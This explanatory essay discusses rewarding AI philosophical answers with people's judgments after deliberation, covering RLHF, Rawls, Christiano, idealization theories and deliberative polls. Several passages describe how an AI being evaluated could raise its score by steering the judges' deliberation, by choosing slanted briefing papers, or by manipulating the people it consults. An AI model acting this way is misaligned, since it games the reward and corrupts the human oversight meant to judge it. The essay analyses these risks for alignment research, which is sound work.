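# People's considered judgments after deliberation as a reward for AI philosophical reasoning

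## Scoring AI philosophy by people's considered judgments

Developers train AI systems partly by scoring their outputs and adjusting the systems to score higher. In mathematics, the score can come from an answer key. Philosophical questions, such as whether it is wrong to eat animals or how much weight future people deserve, have no answer key. One proposal is to have people score the AI's answers, but only after taking time to read, think, and discuss the question with others who disagree. Training would then push the AI towards answers that people still accept after reflection, not just ones that please them on a first reading.

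### Training from human scores

A model's reward is the number that training pushes it to increase. A short program can compute the reward for some tasks, but nobody can write such a program for most of what people ask of a chatbot. For these tasks, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with ChatGPT. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. First, developers start with a language model that can follow a user's question. Second, they collect human judgments of its answers and use them to train another model, the reward model, to predict the score a human judge would give. Third, they have the first model (the "policy") write many answers, rate each with the reward model, and adjust the policy to make highly rated answers more likely. They use a reward model because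 training requires far more ratings than people could supply by hand.

Human ratings are a proxy in this process, a measurable stand-in for what developers want. Lambert explains that developers use data on people's preferences because nobody can write down a precise function for what people want from an answer.

The proxy can fail because the reward model mispredicts the judges or because the judges themselves misjudge the answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) has an example of each. It compared the preferences of four reward models with those of people, using answers that the researchers had altered to bring out a particular bias. The reward models favoured jargon and vague statements much more than people did. They also favoured agreeable answers, but about as much as the human raters did. A more accurate reward model would correct the bias toward jargon but not the bias toward agreeable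 answers, because the raters share it.

### Why philosophy has no checker

Ground truth is an answer key that determines whether an answer is right, independently of the judges. Many mathematics problems have a known final answer, software can check a formal proof line by line, and code can be run against tests. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, note that most reinforcement learning for language models depends on ground-truth labels or task-specific verifiers, which limits it where correctness is ambiguous or expensive to establish.

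Answers to philosophical questions are among the hardest to check. Logic can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but the dispute is usually over the premises, and someone who dislikes the conclusion can always reject one of them. No experiment can show whether a painless death harms a pig. Expert consensus might substitute for proof or experiment, but philosophers agree on too little.

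Rentschler and Roberts train without labels by asking an evaluator model questions such as "Is the answer correct?" and using its probability of a favourable verdict as the reward. On their tests this worked about as well as training on labels. This result is useful, but one can measure accuracy only where labels exist. On the ethics of eating animals, the reward depends on the evaluator's opinion, and it is fair to ask why that opinion should matter. The same question arises for human judges, and the proposal's answer is that their opinion deserves more weight once they have thought about the issue properly.

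### What counts as a considered judgment

The standard account of "properly" comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he wanted a way to test moral principles that would do for ethics roughly what inductive logic does for science, with considered judgments as the evidence.

Rawls first defines a competent judge as someone who has at least normal intelligence, knows the ordinary facts of the world and the particular facts of the case, looks for reasons on both sides, stays open to changing their mind, and allows for their own prejudices. The judge must also be able to imagine every interest at stake as if it were their own. Rawls insists that the definition not depend on which verdicts the judge reaches. He wants to count the agreement of competent judges as a reason for accepting a principle, and that would be circular if judges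 had to accept the principle to be competent. Likewise, if an AI developer recruits judges for holding the right views, the reward will just reproduce those views, and the developer will learn nothing from it.

A competent judge's verdict still has to meet seven conditions before it counts as considered:

- The judge faces no punishment or other foreseeable consequence for deciding one way or the other.
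- The judge does not stand to gain personally.
- The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably a familiar one and not especially hard.
- The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to put their side.
- The judge feels certain of the verdict.
- The verdict is stable: competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases the same way.
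- The verdict is intuitive, meaning that the judge did not reach it by deliberately applying an ethical principle.

Rawls's 1951 conditions exclude hypothetical cases, and therefore most of philosophy's thought experiments. They also exclude contested cases. If a third of competent judges decide one way, a third the other way, and the rest cannot say, none of their verdicts counts as considered. Judgments about eating animals would be excluded too, because most judges eat meat and would rather not stop, which gives them something to gain. The animals also cannot present their side, and thoughtful people disagree. Read strictly, the conditions leave almost nothing to train on for exactly the questions that lack an answer key.

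The later definition is looser. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999, revised edition) describes considered judgments as those people make in conditions that favour the sense of justice, where the usual excuses for a mistake do not apply. He sets aside judgments that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. He presumes that the judge has the ability, the opportunity and the desire to get the matter right. He does not repeat the ban on hypothetical cases or the demand for agreement. He adds that the criteria resemble those for considered judgments on any subject, which allows the idea to be applied beyond justice.

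Even the short list is open to dispute. In *Three assumptions of Rawlsian reflective equilibrium*, Terence Rajivan Edward points out that Rawls assumes readers will agree about which states of mind leave moral judgment undistorted, but a mystic and a sceptic would not. Edward also describes someone who hears a skilled arguer make a strong case for doing something, feels uneasy, and decides not to do it. A rule that discards hesitant judgments would discard this unease. Edward grants that such feelings can easily be wrong, but a scoring rule that ignores them seems rash when the skilled arguer is a language model.

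Rawls also uses considered judgments differently from the way a training process would. He treats them as starting points, which a person may revise after weighing rival theories of justice. He calls the state a person reaches after this weighing reflective equilibrium, and he doubts that anyone can fully reach it. A training process has to stop at some point and record a score, so for that purpose a considered judgment is one that a person holds after adequate time, information and exposure to opposing reasons, in conditions favourable to judging well. These judgments may concern hypothetical cases and contested questions, and judges may reason from principles.

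### From the quick score to the deliberated score

Let q be a question and let a be an answer to it. The quick judgment F(q, a) is the score a person gives the answer at first reading. The deliberated judgment D(q, a; z) is the score the same person gives after weighing the reasons for and against the answer, alone or in discussion. The deliberation inputs z are everything that reaches the person during deliberation: briefing papers, discussion partners, any AI assistance, and the answer itself.

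RLHF with quick ratings trains the policy to raise the average of F(q, a) over the questions people ask and the answers the policy gives. The proposal is to raise the average of D(q, a; z) instead. In principle, the rest of the training process can stay the same, with a reward model that learns to predict D rather than F.

Rewarding considered judgments instead of immediate ones affects training only if deliberation shrinks, widens or reverses the gaps between answers' scores. If a week of thought took one point off every answer, training would push the policy in the same direction as before.

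Suppose someone asks two AI systems whether it is wrong to eat animals that had good lives. The first system replies fluently that the question is deeply personal, that thoughtful people differ, that an animal on a good farm enjoys a life it would otherwise never have had, and that eating such animals can be a balanced and compassionate choice. The second system gives an answer that is harder to read. It considers whether a painless death harms an animal by depriving it of good months or years. It then takes up the argument that the animal owes its life to the farm, and points out that the same argument would excuse killing people bred for the purpose, so a defender of eating meat needs to identify a relevant difference. It finds a few possible differences, some better than others, and reaches a qualified conclusion that most meat-eaters will dislike.

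A judge who eats meat reads both answers and scores the first 8 out of 10 and the second 6. (All the scores here are invented.) She then spends a week on the question, reading a briefing paper with the best case on each side and discussing it in a small group that includes a livestock farmer and a vegan. Midway through, she notices that the first answer leaves out whether killing the animal harms it, which is the main part of the question. She lowers the first answer's score to 5 and raises the second's to 8. Training on F would have made answers like the first more common, while training on D makes them less common.

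She might instead spend the week building a better defence of what she eats and mark the second answer down to 4. Her score might have been different again if the group had included three farmers or three vegans. The notation includes z because D depends on how the deliberation is set up, as well as on the person and the answer. Whoever chooses the briefing papers and the other participants can therefore influence the score. If the AI being evaluated makes those choices, it may be able to raise its score by steering the deliberation, without giving a better answer.

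### Where the idea came from

The proposal grew out of early writing by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who also helped develop RLHF. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano asks how to use a very good prediction algorithm to build a machine that does what its owner wants. He proposes having the algorithm predict what the owner would conclude after reflection.

Christiano's definition of "after reflection" is ambitious. He imagines receiving a question and spending a few days on it with all the normal tools, including reasoning, programming, experiments, and conversation. He also has an oracle, J, which instantly returns his considered judgment on any other question he asks it. R[J] denotes the answers he would give with the oracle's help. J reflects his considered judgment when J = R[J], meaning that another round of reflection would change none of the answers.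 A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided its answers can be random.

A fixed point can exist without being a good answer. Christiano gives the example of an answer that works like a virus, which would be a fixed point because anyone who consulted it would give the same answer to whatever they were considering. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would presumably be stable but bad. Christiano is hopeful that adults are better placed, because they know to ask how they should approach a question and can check their own reasoning in great detail.

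To save labour, the same post proposes that the machine ask the human to work through each question with probability 1%, and otherwise predict what the human would have said. The occasional real answers keep the predictor accurate. A related post, *Reward engineering*, applies this method to training. When human feedback is the real objective but takes too much labour to collect often, it proposes training a learner to predict the human judgments and using its predictions as the feedback. This is essentially a reward model, and the judgments it predicts can be slow, considered ones.

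Owain Evans, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, combined these ideas in his 2017 workshop slides, *Predicting Slow Judgment*. He describes an agent that takes whichever action would receive the highest approval after slow judgment, for example after five days of thinking, and credits Christiano's work on "approval-directed" agents. Evans also explains why a developer should not rely on an easy-to-collect signal such as a person's quick reaction. Such signals correlate with slow judgments, so optimising for them may work at first, but the correlation breaks down as optimisation continues.

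The slides list two obstacles. Slow judgments draw on mathematics, experiments and moral deliberation, so a model that predicts them well needs much of the ability that goes into making them. They are also scarce. Ought, a research organisation that worked with Evans on the project, estimated that one could take five hours. The group planned to collect many quick judgments and a few slow ones, and to use the quick ones to help predict the slow ones. It tried this in a study published in 2018.

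On one slide, Evans considers the objection that the target should be the truth, not what a person ends up thinking. He replies that the slow judgments of ultimate interest depend on preferences and are not objectively true or false. Many philosophers would reject this reply for ethics, and nearly all would reject it for some other parts of philosophy. If there is a fact about whether eating the animal in the example is wrong, then D is another proxy for it, perhaps better than F but able to go wrong in the same general way. D is more closely linked to the truth on theories that ground value in ideal reflection, but the reflection those theories describe is much more idealized than a week with a briefing paper.

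### What the proposal needs

Either way, D has to be enough better than F to justify the cost. People who deliberate may notice what an answer left out, but they may also become more confident in what they already believed or drift towards the group's view. Which of these happens, and when, is largely an empirical question.

The next difficulty is collecting enough judgments. At five hours each, ten thousand judgments would take 25 people about a year of full-time work (50,000 hours), not counting the cost of discussion groups. However good D is, the proposal is too expensive unless a reward model can learn D from a small number of real deliberations.

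A judge who deliberates for a week takes in far more than one who reads an answer and clicks, and more and more of what people read comes from AI systems. Longer deliberation therefore gives a capable model more chances to influence the judgment. The same process that makes considered judgments more trustworthy than quick ones when judges are left alone may make them easier to corrupt when a model can influence what the judges read.

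## Philosophical arguments about the authority of reflection

A developer who pays people to think for a week before scoring an AI's answer assumes that this score has more authority than the one they would have given at the start. Philosophers explain that authority in two quite different ways, and the two explanations disagree about what goes wrong when someone tampers with people's deliberation.

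### Reflection as an instrument and as a standard

On the epistemic reading, reflection is one way to discover a truth that does not depend on it. Whether killing a happy pig is wrong does not depend on what anyone concludes. On the constitutive reading, there is no truth beyond what people would conclude after ideal reflection, so if the killing is wrong, it is wrong because they would condemn it.

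Suppose the epistemic reading is correct, and let T(q, a) be how good an answer really is. The deliberated score is then a measurement of T:

D(q, a; z) = T(q, a) + e(q, a; z)

Here e is whatever error the deliberation leaves in. If an AI slips a slanted briefing paper into z and its score goes up, e has grown and T has not moved. Measurement errors have familiar remedies. The developer can vary the set-up and see whether the scores hold still, or run the same procedure on questions with known answers and count the mistakes. (Counting mistakes helps only if a procedure that works on those questions also works on ethics.)

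On the constitutive reading, how good an answer is depends on D(q, a; z\*), where z\* stands for the ideal deliberation inputs. The slanted briefing paper can still count as a source of error, because z was not z\*. But this requires an account of what makes z\* ideal. The account can't be that z\* leads to the right verdicts, since the verdicts are right only because z\* leads to them. An obvious alternative is to let people's own standards of good reflection determine z\*. But an AI could then change z\*, and the right answers with it, by slowly convincing people that the best briefing papers are the ones it writes. A developer who checked the verdicts against the changed standard would find that they matched.

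### The ideal observer and its relatives

Roderick Firth gave a classic version of the constitutive reading in 1952. He proposed that calling an act right means saying that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer knows every non-ethical fact and can imagine all of them vividly. Firth excluded ethical facts because the definition would be circular if the observer already knew what was right. Rawls had refused to define competent judges by their verdicts for much the same reason.

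*A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), by Richard Brandt, starts instead from an ordinary person who goes through what Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy, which means confronting the relevant facts and logic vividly and at the right moments. The desires that survive count as rational. Brandt ruled out any influence from the prestige of a speaker, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, or artificially induced feelings. That list is a reasonable starting point for anyone writing briefing papers for human judges, though it is hard to apply. For example, a slaughter statistic and a film from a slaughterhouse may convey the same fact. The film is more vivid, which Brandt wants, but whoever chose it may also have chosen it for the feelings it produces.

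Peter Railton's account of a person's good appeals to the advice of an informed version of that person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reconstructs the steps that lead to this account. The first proposal is that something is good for a person if and only if she desires it. This fails because she may want a drug without knowing its long-term effects. The next proposal considers what she would desire with full information about the drug. She would arguably also need to know the alternatives, understand what she learned, reason properly, and know from experience what each option would do to her. But someone who met all these conditions may no longer be much like her. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose fully informed counterpart has learned to enjoy proving theorems. The counterpart's appetite for hard mathematics has little to do with what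 makes a good life for the labourer.

Railton's solution, in a passage quoted in Metapsychology's review of *Facts, Values, and Norms*, is to imagine an actual individual, A, with full information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. He calls this idealized version A+ and asks what A+ would want A to want, rather than what A+ wants for himself. The answer determines what is good for A.

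In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), David Lewis offers a more general formula, in which values are whatever we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He lists five questions that the formula leaves open, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

Firth was analysing ethical terms, while Railton uses A+ to define only what is good for A. Most of the criticism below also concerns a person's own good, but scoring an answer about eating animals involves judging right and wrong, or judging the quality of the answer's reasoning. The objections therefore apply to such scoring only where they concern idealization itself.

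### Why idealize at all?

David Enoch raised the most basic objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005). Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) sets out the objection and tries to answer it. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to charge her watch's battery, because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would do just as well. Similarly, it makes sense to inform a judge who is tracking an independent truth. But if people's responses create the truth, it is unclear why their informed responses should count instead of the ones they already have. Enoch thinks it is ad hoc to reply that uninformed responses give implausible results, because this only adjusts the theory to fit the answers its defenders already wanted.

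If Enoch is right, a developer who accepts the constitutive reading has no good reason to prefer D to F, and only the epistemic reading could justify paying for deliberation.

Sobel replies that idealization has a purpose that someone who grounds value in desires can accept. A desire based on false beliefs is in a sense for the option as the person wrongly imagines it. He compares idealizing to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester has her cleanse her palate between flavours, varies the order, and makes sure she is equally hungry each time. The tester doesn't need to know her favourite in advance, and can run the test double-blind. The precautions give her an accurate impression of each flavour but don't determine which one she prefers. Sobel also doubts that anyone trying to rig a theory would choose full information, since it is so hard to know what a fully informed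 person would want. The title of Enoch's rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, suggests that he was not persuaded.

The ice-cream test is a good model for part of a deliberation. If the judges scoring an answer about farming don't know how farms kill pigs, telling them is like cleansing the palate. The test is a worse model for an evening's argument with a vegan, who may offer few new facts and many reasons. Sobel also grants that the subjectivist analysis is far more contentious outside matters of taste. He mentions another defence of idealization that might apply more widely, which is that a person who forms her desires in the light of the facts is more rational. He sets it aside because it doesn't seem to be what the main defenders of idealization had in mind.

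### Could anyone be fully informed?

Fifteen years earlier, Sobel himself had argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the approach is unworkable. David Velleman, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb published related criticisms between 1988 and 1995. An account like Railton's is correct only if a fully informed advisor is possible, the advisor would reach one verdict, and this verdict has authority over the actual person.

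The critics mainly questioned whether such an advisor is possible. To rank the lives open to someone, the advisor must know what each is like from the inside. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, reconstructs the 1994 argument as a dilemma about an advisor who lives the lives one after another. If she remembers the earlier lives, she no longer experiences the later ones as their owner would. Sobel's example is that someone who has had several kisses can't find out what another would have been like as the first. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she makes her judgments at different times, with different information, and they may conflict.

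Rosati's version concerns character. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness. The choice is about which sensibilities to have. An advisor able to appreciate both lives fully would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

These arguments are clever, but they have decent replies. Norlin points out that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine the advisor leads to vexing problems, not that the advisor is impossible. Her arguments also apply only to accounts on which the advisor knows everything there is to know. Rosati might herself accept an account on which "full information" means everything the person is capable of knowing. Gwern rejects the assumption that the advisor must never err, since for any ethical system one can construct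 cases in which an agent following it might err. Among the replies Gwern surveys, Stephen Campbell compares lives in pairs and settles for a rough ranking, while Anton Tupa denies that one must adopt the viewpoint of a life to assess it.

The impossibility of omniscience is not much of a problem for a training proposal whose judges get a week and a briefing paper. But partial knowledge, unlike omniscience, can take many forms, so someone has to choose which facts the judges learn, how many, and in what order.

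### Why should the advisor's opinion count?

Even if the advisor exists and has a view, the advisor may not care about the same things as the person being advised, and Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. In Norlin's summary, the advisor needs empathy to grasp how a blunt person's remarks hurt her friends. The blunt person may lack that empathy, so the advisor's wishes may not move her. She is like someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself would order the chocolate pie.

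Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare present Loeb's challenge as a conflict between the principle that how well a person's life goes depends on what she desires and the principle that it depends on how well she grasps the facts. Loeb argues that full-information accounts can accommodate either principle but not both. Improving the advisor's knowledge risks making its desires less the person's own.

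Defenders of the account can answer part of this criticism. Rosati complains that the account ties a person to her current motives, even though she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that those ideals are among her motives too. A person who wants to be less blunt already has some reason to listen to an advisor who isn't blunt.

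Shemmer raises the problem for Railton's advice model with a case of religious conversion. A person's fully informed self converts, which the information permits but does not require, and now wants the actual self to convert too. It isn't clear why the actual self should. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would make the account circular, because benevolence means concern for a person's good, which the account is supposed to define. Shemmer instead requires that the advisor be able to justify the advice, at least in principle, to someone the actual person reasonably trusts. He then argues that even this version conflicts with ordinary intuitions about well-being.

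The user of a trained AI is like the unconverted self in that she receives an answer other people came to favour after a week of deliberation she took no part in. On the epistemic reading, trusting that answer is like trusting a doctor, provided the judges' deliberation is reliable. On the constitutive reading, she can ask why their reflection should settle anything for her. Shemmer's condition suggests that rewarding answers whose reasons she could follow and check for herself would be a partial remedy.

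### Reflection that ends in more than one place

The same person can also reach different conclusions depending on the order in which she reads the same material. Suppose the judge in the eating-animals example reads a farmer's memoir and then a philosopher's case against farming. She may think the philosopher has no firsthand experience of farm animals. If she reads the philosopher first, she may think the memoir is making excuses for farming. This is path dependence, and how often it happens is an empirical question.

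On the epistemic reading, at most one of two conflicting conclusions is correct, and the order in which people read the arguments is a source of error. On the constitutive reading, both conclusions have an equal claim to being correct unless something makes one path of deliberation ideal.

More information might not settle what a judge should value for its own sake. She still has to decide how much weight to give her intuitions when they conflict with a simple and attractive principle. If she couldn't work out what to value from the facts she already had, it is hard to see why more facts of the same kind would help.

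Her own standards of good reflection are another candidate. But she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about pigs. Some people also have poor standards, such as closing the subject once they feel sure. And if a method she trusts implies that she should give up something she cherishes, she can reasonably conclude that the method is at fault.

Appealing instead to the standards she would have after ideal reflection is circular. It also sets a very low bar, because people come to approve of all sorts of processes they have been through. Converts to a cult usually think well of their conversion. Christiano's virus-like answer, which reproduces itself in anyone who consults it, also passes this test.

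Defenders of the constitutive reading can hope that reasonable paths of reflection mostly converge, or they can accept that some moral questions have no determinate answer. There may still be moral truths, just as there are bald people even though nobody can say exactly how little hair makes someone bald. Different paths might lead a person to different views about painless slaughter, even if most of them lead to the view that starving a pig for fun is wrong.

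For training, what matters is the gap between two answers' scores. Let

Δ(z) = D(q, a₂; z) − D(q, a₁; z)

In the eating-animals example, after one week of deliberation the judge gave the evasive answer a₁ a score of 5 and the careful answer a₂ a score of 8, so Δ was +3. In another possible week, the judge marked the careful answer down to 4. If the evasive answer kept its original 8, Δ was −4. Training on the average of the two, −0.5, would slightly favour the evasive answer, although neither week ended near a tie. A more cautious developer would train only on comparisons where Δ has the same sign across many reasonable set-ups, but this may discard the questions on which people most wanted help.

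### Plausibility as a target and as a test

A considered judgment is still a judgment that an answer seems right. Alignment researchers have argued over whether to train an AI to produce philosophy that seems right.

One side thinks there is no real alternative to rewarding people's considered judgments. A developer could train a model to imitate human writing and prompt it for philosophy, but imitation alone probably won't produce useful answers, and what people write already reflects what they find plausible. Rewarding consistency only selects for a particular kind of plausibility. Training a model in an environment where good philosophy helps it achieve something else might make it competent at philosophy, but wouldn't make it share its best philosophy when asked, and it's unclear what such an environment would look like. People also select for plausibility when they think alone, keeping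 the ideas that seem good to them. But a person is equally capable when producing ideas and when judging them, while a strong model can be more capable than the people judging it.

The other side points out that people who start out confused about philosophy can find incompatible philosophies highly plausible, depending on the path their thinking takes. Analytic, continental and non-Western philosophy all have thoughtful adherents. An AI trained to be as plausible as possible could end up in any of these traditions, or in a new one, with little assurance that it had found the truth. On this view, developers should build philosophical competence in some other way, have independent grounds for trusting it, and use plausibility only to catch errors. Ideally they would first work out what philosophical reasoning is and design the training around that.

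It makes sense to keep plausibility as a test, because a score that training does not optimize is more likely to keep its usual relationship to quality. But nobody yet has the independent grounds this approach requires. Deliberated scores could serve as a reward or as a test. As a reward, they are a more demanding kind of plausibility, and the extra time somewhat narrows the gap between judge and model. As a test, they require far fewer judgments, since auditing a finished model takes fewer than training one. But a developer who keeps retraining the model until it passes is using the test as a reward again.

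### Human-like philosophy, and whose

In the 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, argues that AIs should do the sort of philosophy humans would endorse on reflection. This target is close to the one in the training proposal. He says "human-like" instead of "correct" because some philosophical questions may have no correct answer.

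He sees philosophy as extending concepts to unfamiliar cases, which AIs will have to do constantly. His example is whether pigs may be used in medical experiments. There may be no single right way to extend existing moral practice to that case, yet people may care deeply about extending it in their own way, even if they can't say what that way is. Teaching an AI to do this could be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

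Carlsmith distinguishes an AI's capability to do the kind of philosophy people would endorse on reflection from its disposition to actually do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to acquire the capability eventually, since they will understand human reasoning better than humans do, but he worries more about the disposition. Training on scores that people give after deliberation is one way to address the disposition, because it rewards the model for philosophy that reflective people accept.

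The result is hard to evaluate. A developer can grade an AI's forecasts on events that have already happened. Carlsmith notes that in ethics one can observe a consensus forming, but this does not show that the consensus is right. He recommends collecting excellent human examples, especially of people extending a concept in a live situation, and using the best human evaluators, who can often judge reasoning they could not have produced. A week of structured deliberation is one attempt to evaluate reasoning that well.

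He does not think an AI's philosophy has to match people's exactly. An AI that has a slightly alien concept of honesty, and extends it in a slightly alien way, could still be honest in the cases that matter. People often get philosophical questions wrong without disastrous results. He makes an exception for errors that could put civilization permanently on the wrong path. His main example is manipulation, where an AI may be unable to consult people neutrally because the way it asks determines their answer. If he is right about the ordinary cases, a reward based on decent but imperfect deliberation could be good enough for much of philosophy, but least adequate on the question of how an AI may influence the people it talks to.

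Lewis's question of who "we" are remains. Carlsmith compares "whose version of philosophy?" with "aligned to whom?", a question people already ask about AI values in general. Two people can start with similar values and refine them differently. Carlsmith assumes that an AI should follow the refinement of a human or a group of humans, but takes no position on whose. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls non-convergence a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's, which define value by "our" responses, because we may respond differently from one another.

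Suppose one developer recruits Buddhist monks as judges and another recruits cattle ranchers. Both run the deliberation flawlessly, and the two groups reach opposite verdicts on eating animals. On the epistemic reading, at least one group is mistaken, and the disagreement is a reason to trust the procedure less. On the constitutive reading, neither group need be mistaken. Each developer has trained an AI on the reflection of the people it happened to recruit, and more reflection by either group won't show whom the developers should have recruited.

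## Field experiments: deliberative polls

A developer who doesn't want to choose which group the judges come from could draw them from the public at random. Political scientists have done something similar for about thirty years in deliberative polls. James Fishkin, now at Stanford, began developing the method in the late 1980s and ran the first poll in 1994, in Britain. Participants answer the same questions before and after they deliberate, so the poll measures how far their considered judgments differ from their quick ones.

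### How a deliberative poll works

1. The organizers draw a random sample of the public and survey it before anyone has seen or discussed any material.
2. An advisory committee whose members hold different views checks the briefing materials, which give arguments for and against each proposal.
3. The participants travel to one place, usually for a weekend, and the organizers assign them at random to small groups. Each group has a moderator who keeps the discussion going without taking sides.
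4. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
5. The participants answer the original questionnaire again, in confidence.
6. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without receiving the briefing or joining the discussions.

The first survey roughly records F and the last one D, while the briefing, group discussions and experts make up z. The match is rough because participants rate policy proposals rather than an AI's answers.

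Opinions also change because of the news, or because people have already answered the questions once. Researchers therefore subtract the control group's change:

effect = (after − before, deliberators) − (after − before, controls)

A deliberative poll collects private scores and does not ask the group for a verdict, as a jury must give, or a joint recommendation, as some other deliberative methods require. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Deliberative Distortions?*. If organizers ask a group to agree, growing agreement may show only that people did what the organizers wanted. People may also join an emerging majority, so moderators discourage votes and shows of hands. Private scores also preserve disagreement. Knowing that a group split evenly on painless slaughter is more useful to a developer than having a statement that everyone was willing to sign.

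Private questionnaires don't make the scores independent, though. Thirteen people who spend a weekend together hear many of the same arguments. If scores within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n people in groups of m carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

people who deliberated separately. With 520 people, groups of 13 and a ρ of 0.1 (an invented figure), that is about 236.

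### America in One Room

In September 2019, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend at a Dallas hotel for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) describe the event and follow the participants for more than a year. NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, recruited the participants and 844 controls. The participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, and questioned experts on each topic. They rated 47 proposals before and after the event, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

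The weekend produced about 24,600 ratings made after deliberation, but participants had little time to deliberate on each proposal. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, so if each topic had one group session and one expert session, each proposal got about 20 minutes.

The researchers classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarized. On these, at least 15% of Democrats chose one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans chose the other. Most members of each party who took a side also agreed with their own party's extreme. The 2024 paper reports that deliberation significantly reduced polarization on 20 of the 26.

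In the team's 2021 paper, the parties' average ratings moved closer together on 22 proposals, and the researchers counted 19 of these movements as significant. After they subtracted the control group's changes, the count was 20, which is presumably the source of the 2024 figure. Both the 19 and the 20 include a proposal to rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, although the gap between the parties did not shrink significantly there. The team included it because Republicans switched from opposing the agreement to supporting it, which put both parties on the same side.

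Two parties can move closer together even when both shift in the same direction. Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 82% to 59%, while Republican opposition rose from 63% to 71%. The gap narrowed because Democrats moved further.

Vince Bzdek's 2026 column *Can deliberation save democracy?* describes two of the largest changes. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to come back fell from 79% to 40%. Many Republicans had worried that these immigrants paid no taxes and might commit crimes. Fishkin attributes the change to evidence that they pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from 62% to 21% after they considered the cost. In both cases people seem to have reacted to a better description of the proposal, much as Sobel's ice-cream taster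 reacts to a cleaner palate.

Average opinion moved right on the economy and left on the other four topics, so deliberation did more than shift every rating by the same amount.

### Ten months later

Fishkin and colleagues combined each person's ratings of the 26 polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). They asked the same questions again in July 2020. The last column of this table shows the movement back as a fraction of the original movement.

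| Topic | Before | Just after | Ten months later | Share of shift lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 72% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 84% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 85% |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 8% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | more than 100% |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 67% |

On immigration, the average fell by 1.17 points over the weekend and then rose by 0.84, reversing 72% of the shift. Views on health care barely moved back, while views on the environment, which had hardly shifted over the weekend, ended slightly to the right of where they began. Even the remaining shifts may have little to do with the weekend, because the long-term effect on policy views seems to disappear when the deliberators are compared with the controls.

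Fishkin and his colleagues reply that this doesn't matter for the poll's main purpose, which is to find out what the public thinks when the issues are fresh and people have engaged with the competing arguments. Afterwards people's memories fade, they return to their usual friends and media, and they hear new and perhaps one-sided reports. In this case the participants went home to a bitter presidential campaign.

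This is a reasonable defence of the poll as advice to a government. Whether a reward should use the September score or the July score depends on why people changed back. The September score is better if they forgot good arguments, and the July score is better if the mood of the weekend had swayed them. A developer could try to find out which happened by reminding people of the arguments months later and seeing whether their earlier ratings return.

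Waiting ten months also adds ten months of reading and conversation to z, and gives an AI more time to influence the judges. I'm inclined to reward the immediate score, but only on comparisons where the judges give the same answer when they look again a few weeks later.

Deliberation may have had a lasting effect on voting intentions, even though the changes in policy views did not last. Just before the 2020 election, 59.5% of the deliberators intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% of the controls. Part of this gap existed before the weekend, because the deliberators were already somewhat more liberal. To allow for such differences, the researchers built a model that predicted the controls' votes from their characteristics before the weekend, then applied it to the deliberators. The model underpredicted support for Biden mainly among people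 with scores between 3 and 5.

The researchers attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". Deliberators followed the campaign more closely, knew more about politics and were more likely to think their opinions worth hearing. But the researchers estimate that the weekend's change in policy views accounts for only about two percentage points of extra support for Biden, and even this estimate assumes that no unmeasured factor affected both policy views and support for Biden. Much of the gap remains unexplained. A week spent scoring answers about farming could likewise change the judges in ways their scores don't show.

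### Reading and discussion

Discussion groups are expensive. If people changed their minds just as much after only reading the briefing, a developer could send judges the document instead of bringing them together to discuss it.

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues tested this in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), using a deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut. Participants discussed whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share some of their property tax revenue. Half the groups started with the airport and half with revenue sharing, and everyone answered a survey between the two sessions. At that point all had received the same briefing materials, but each half had formally discussed only one issue.

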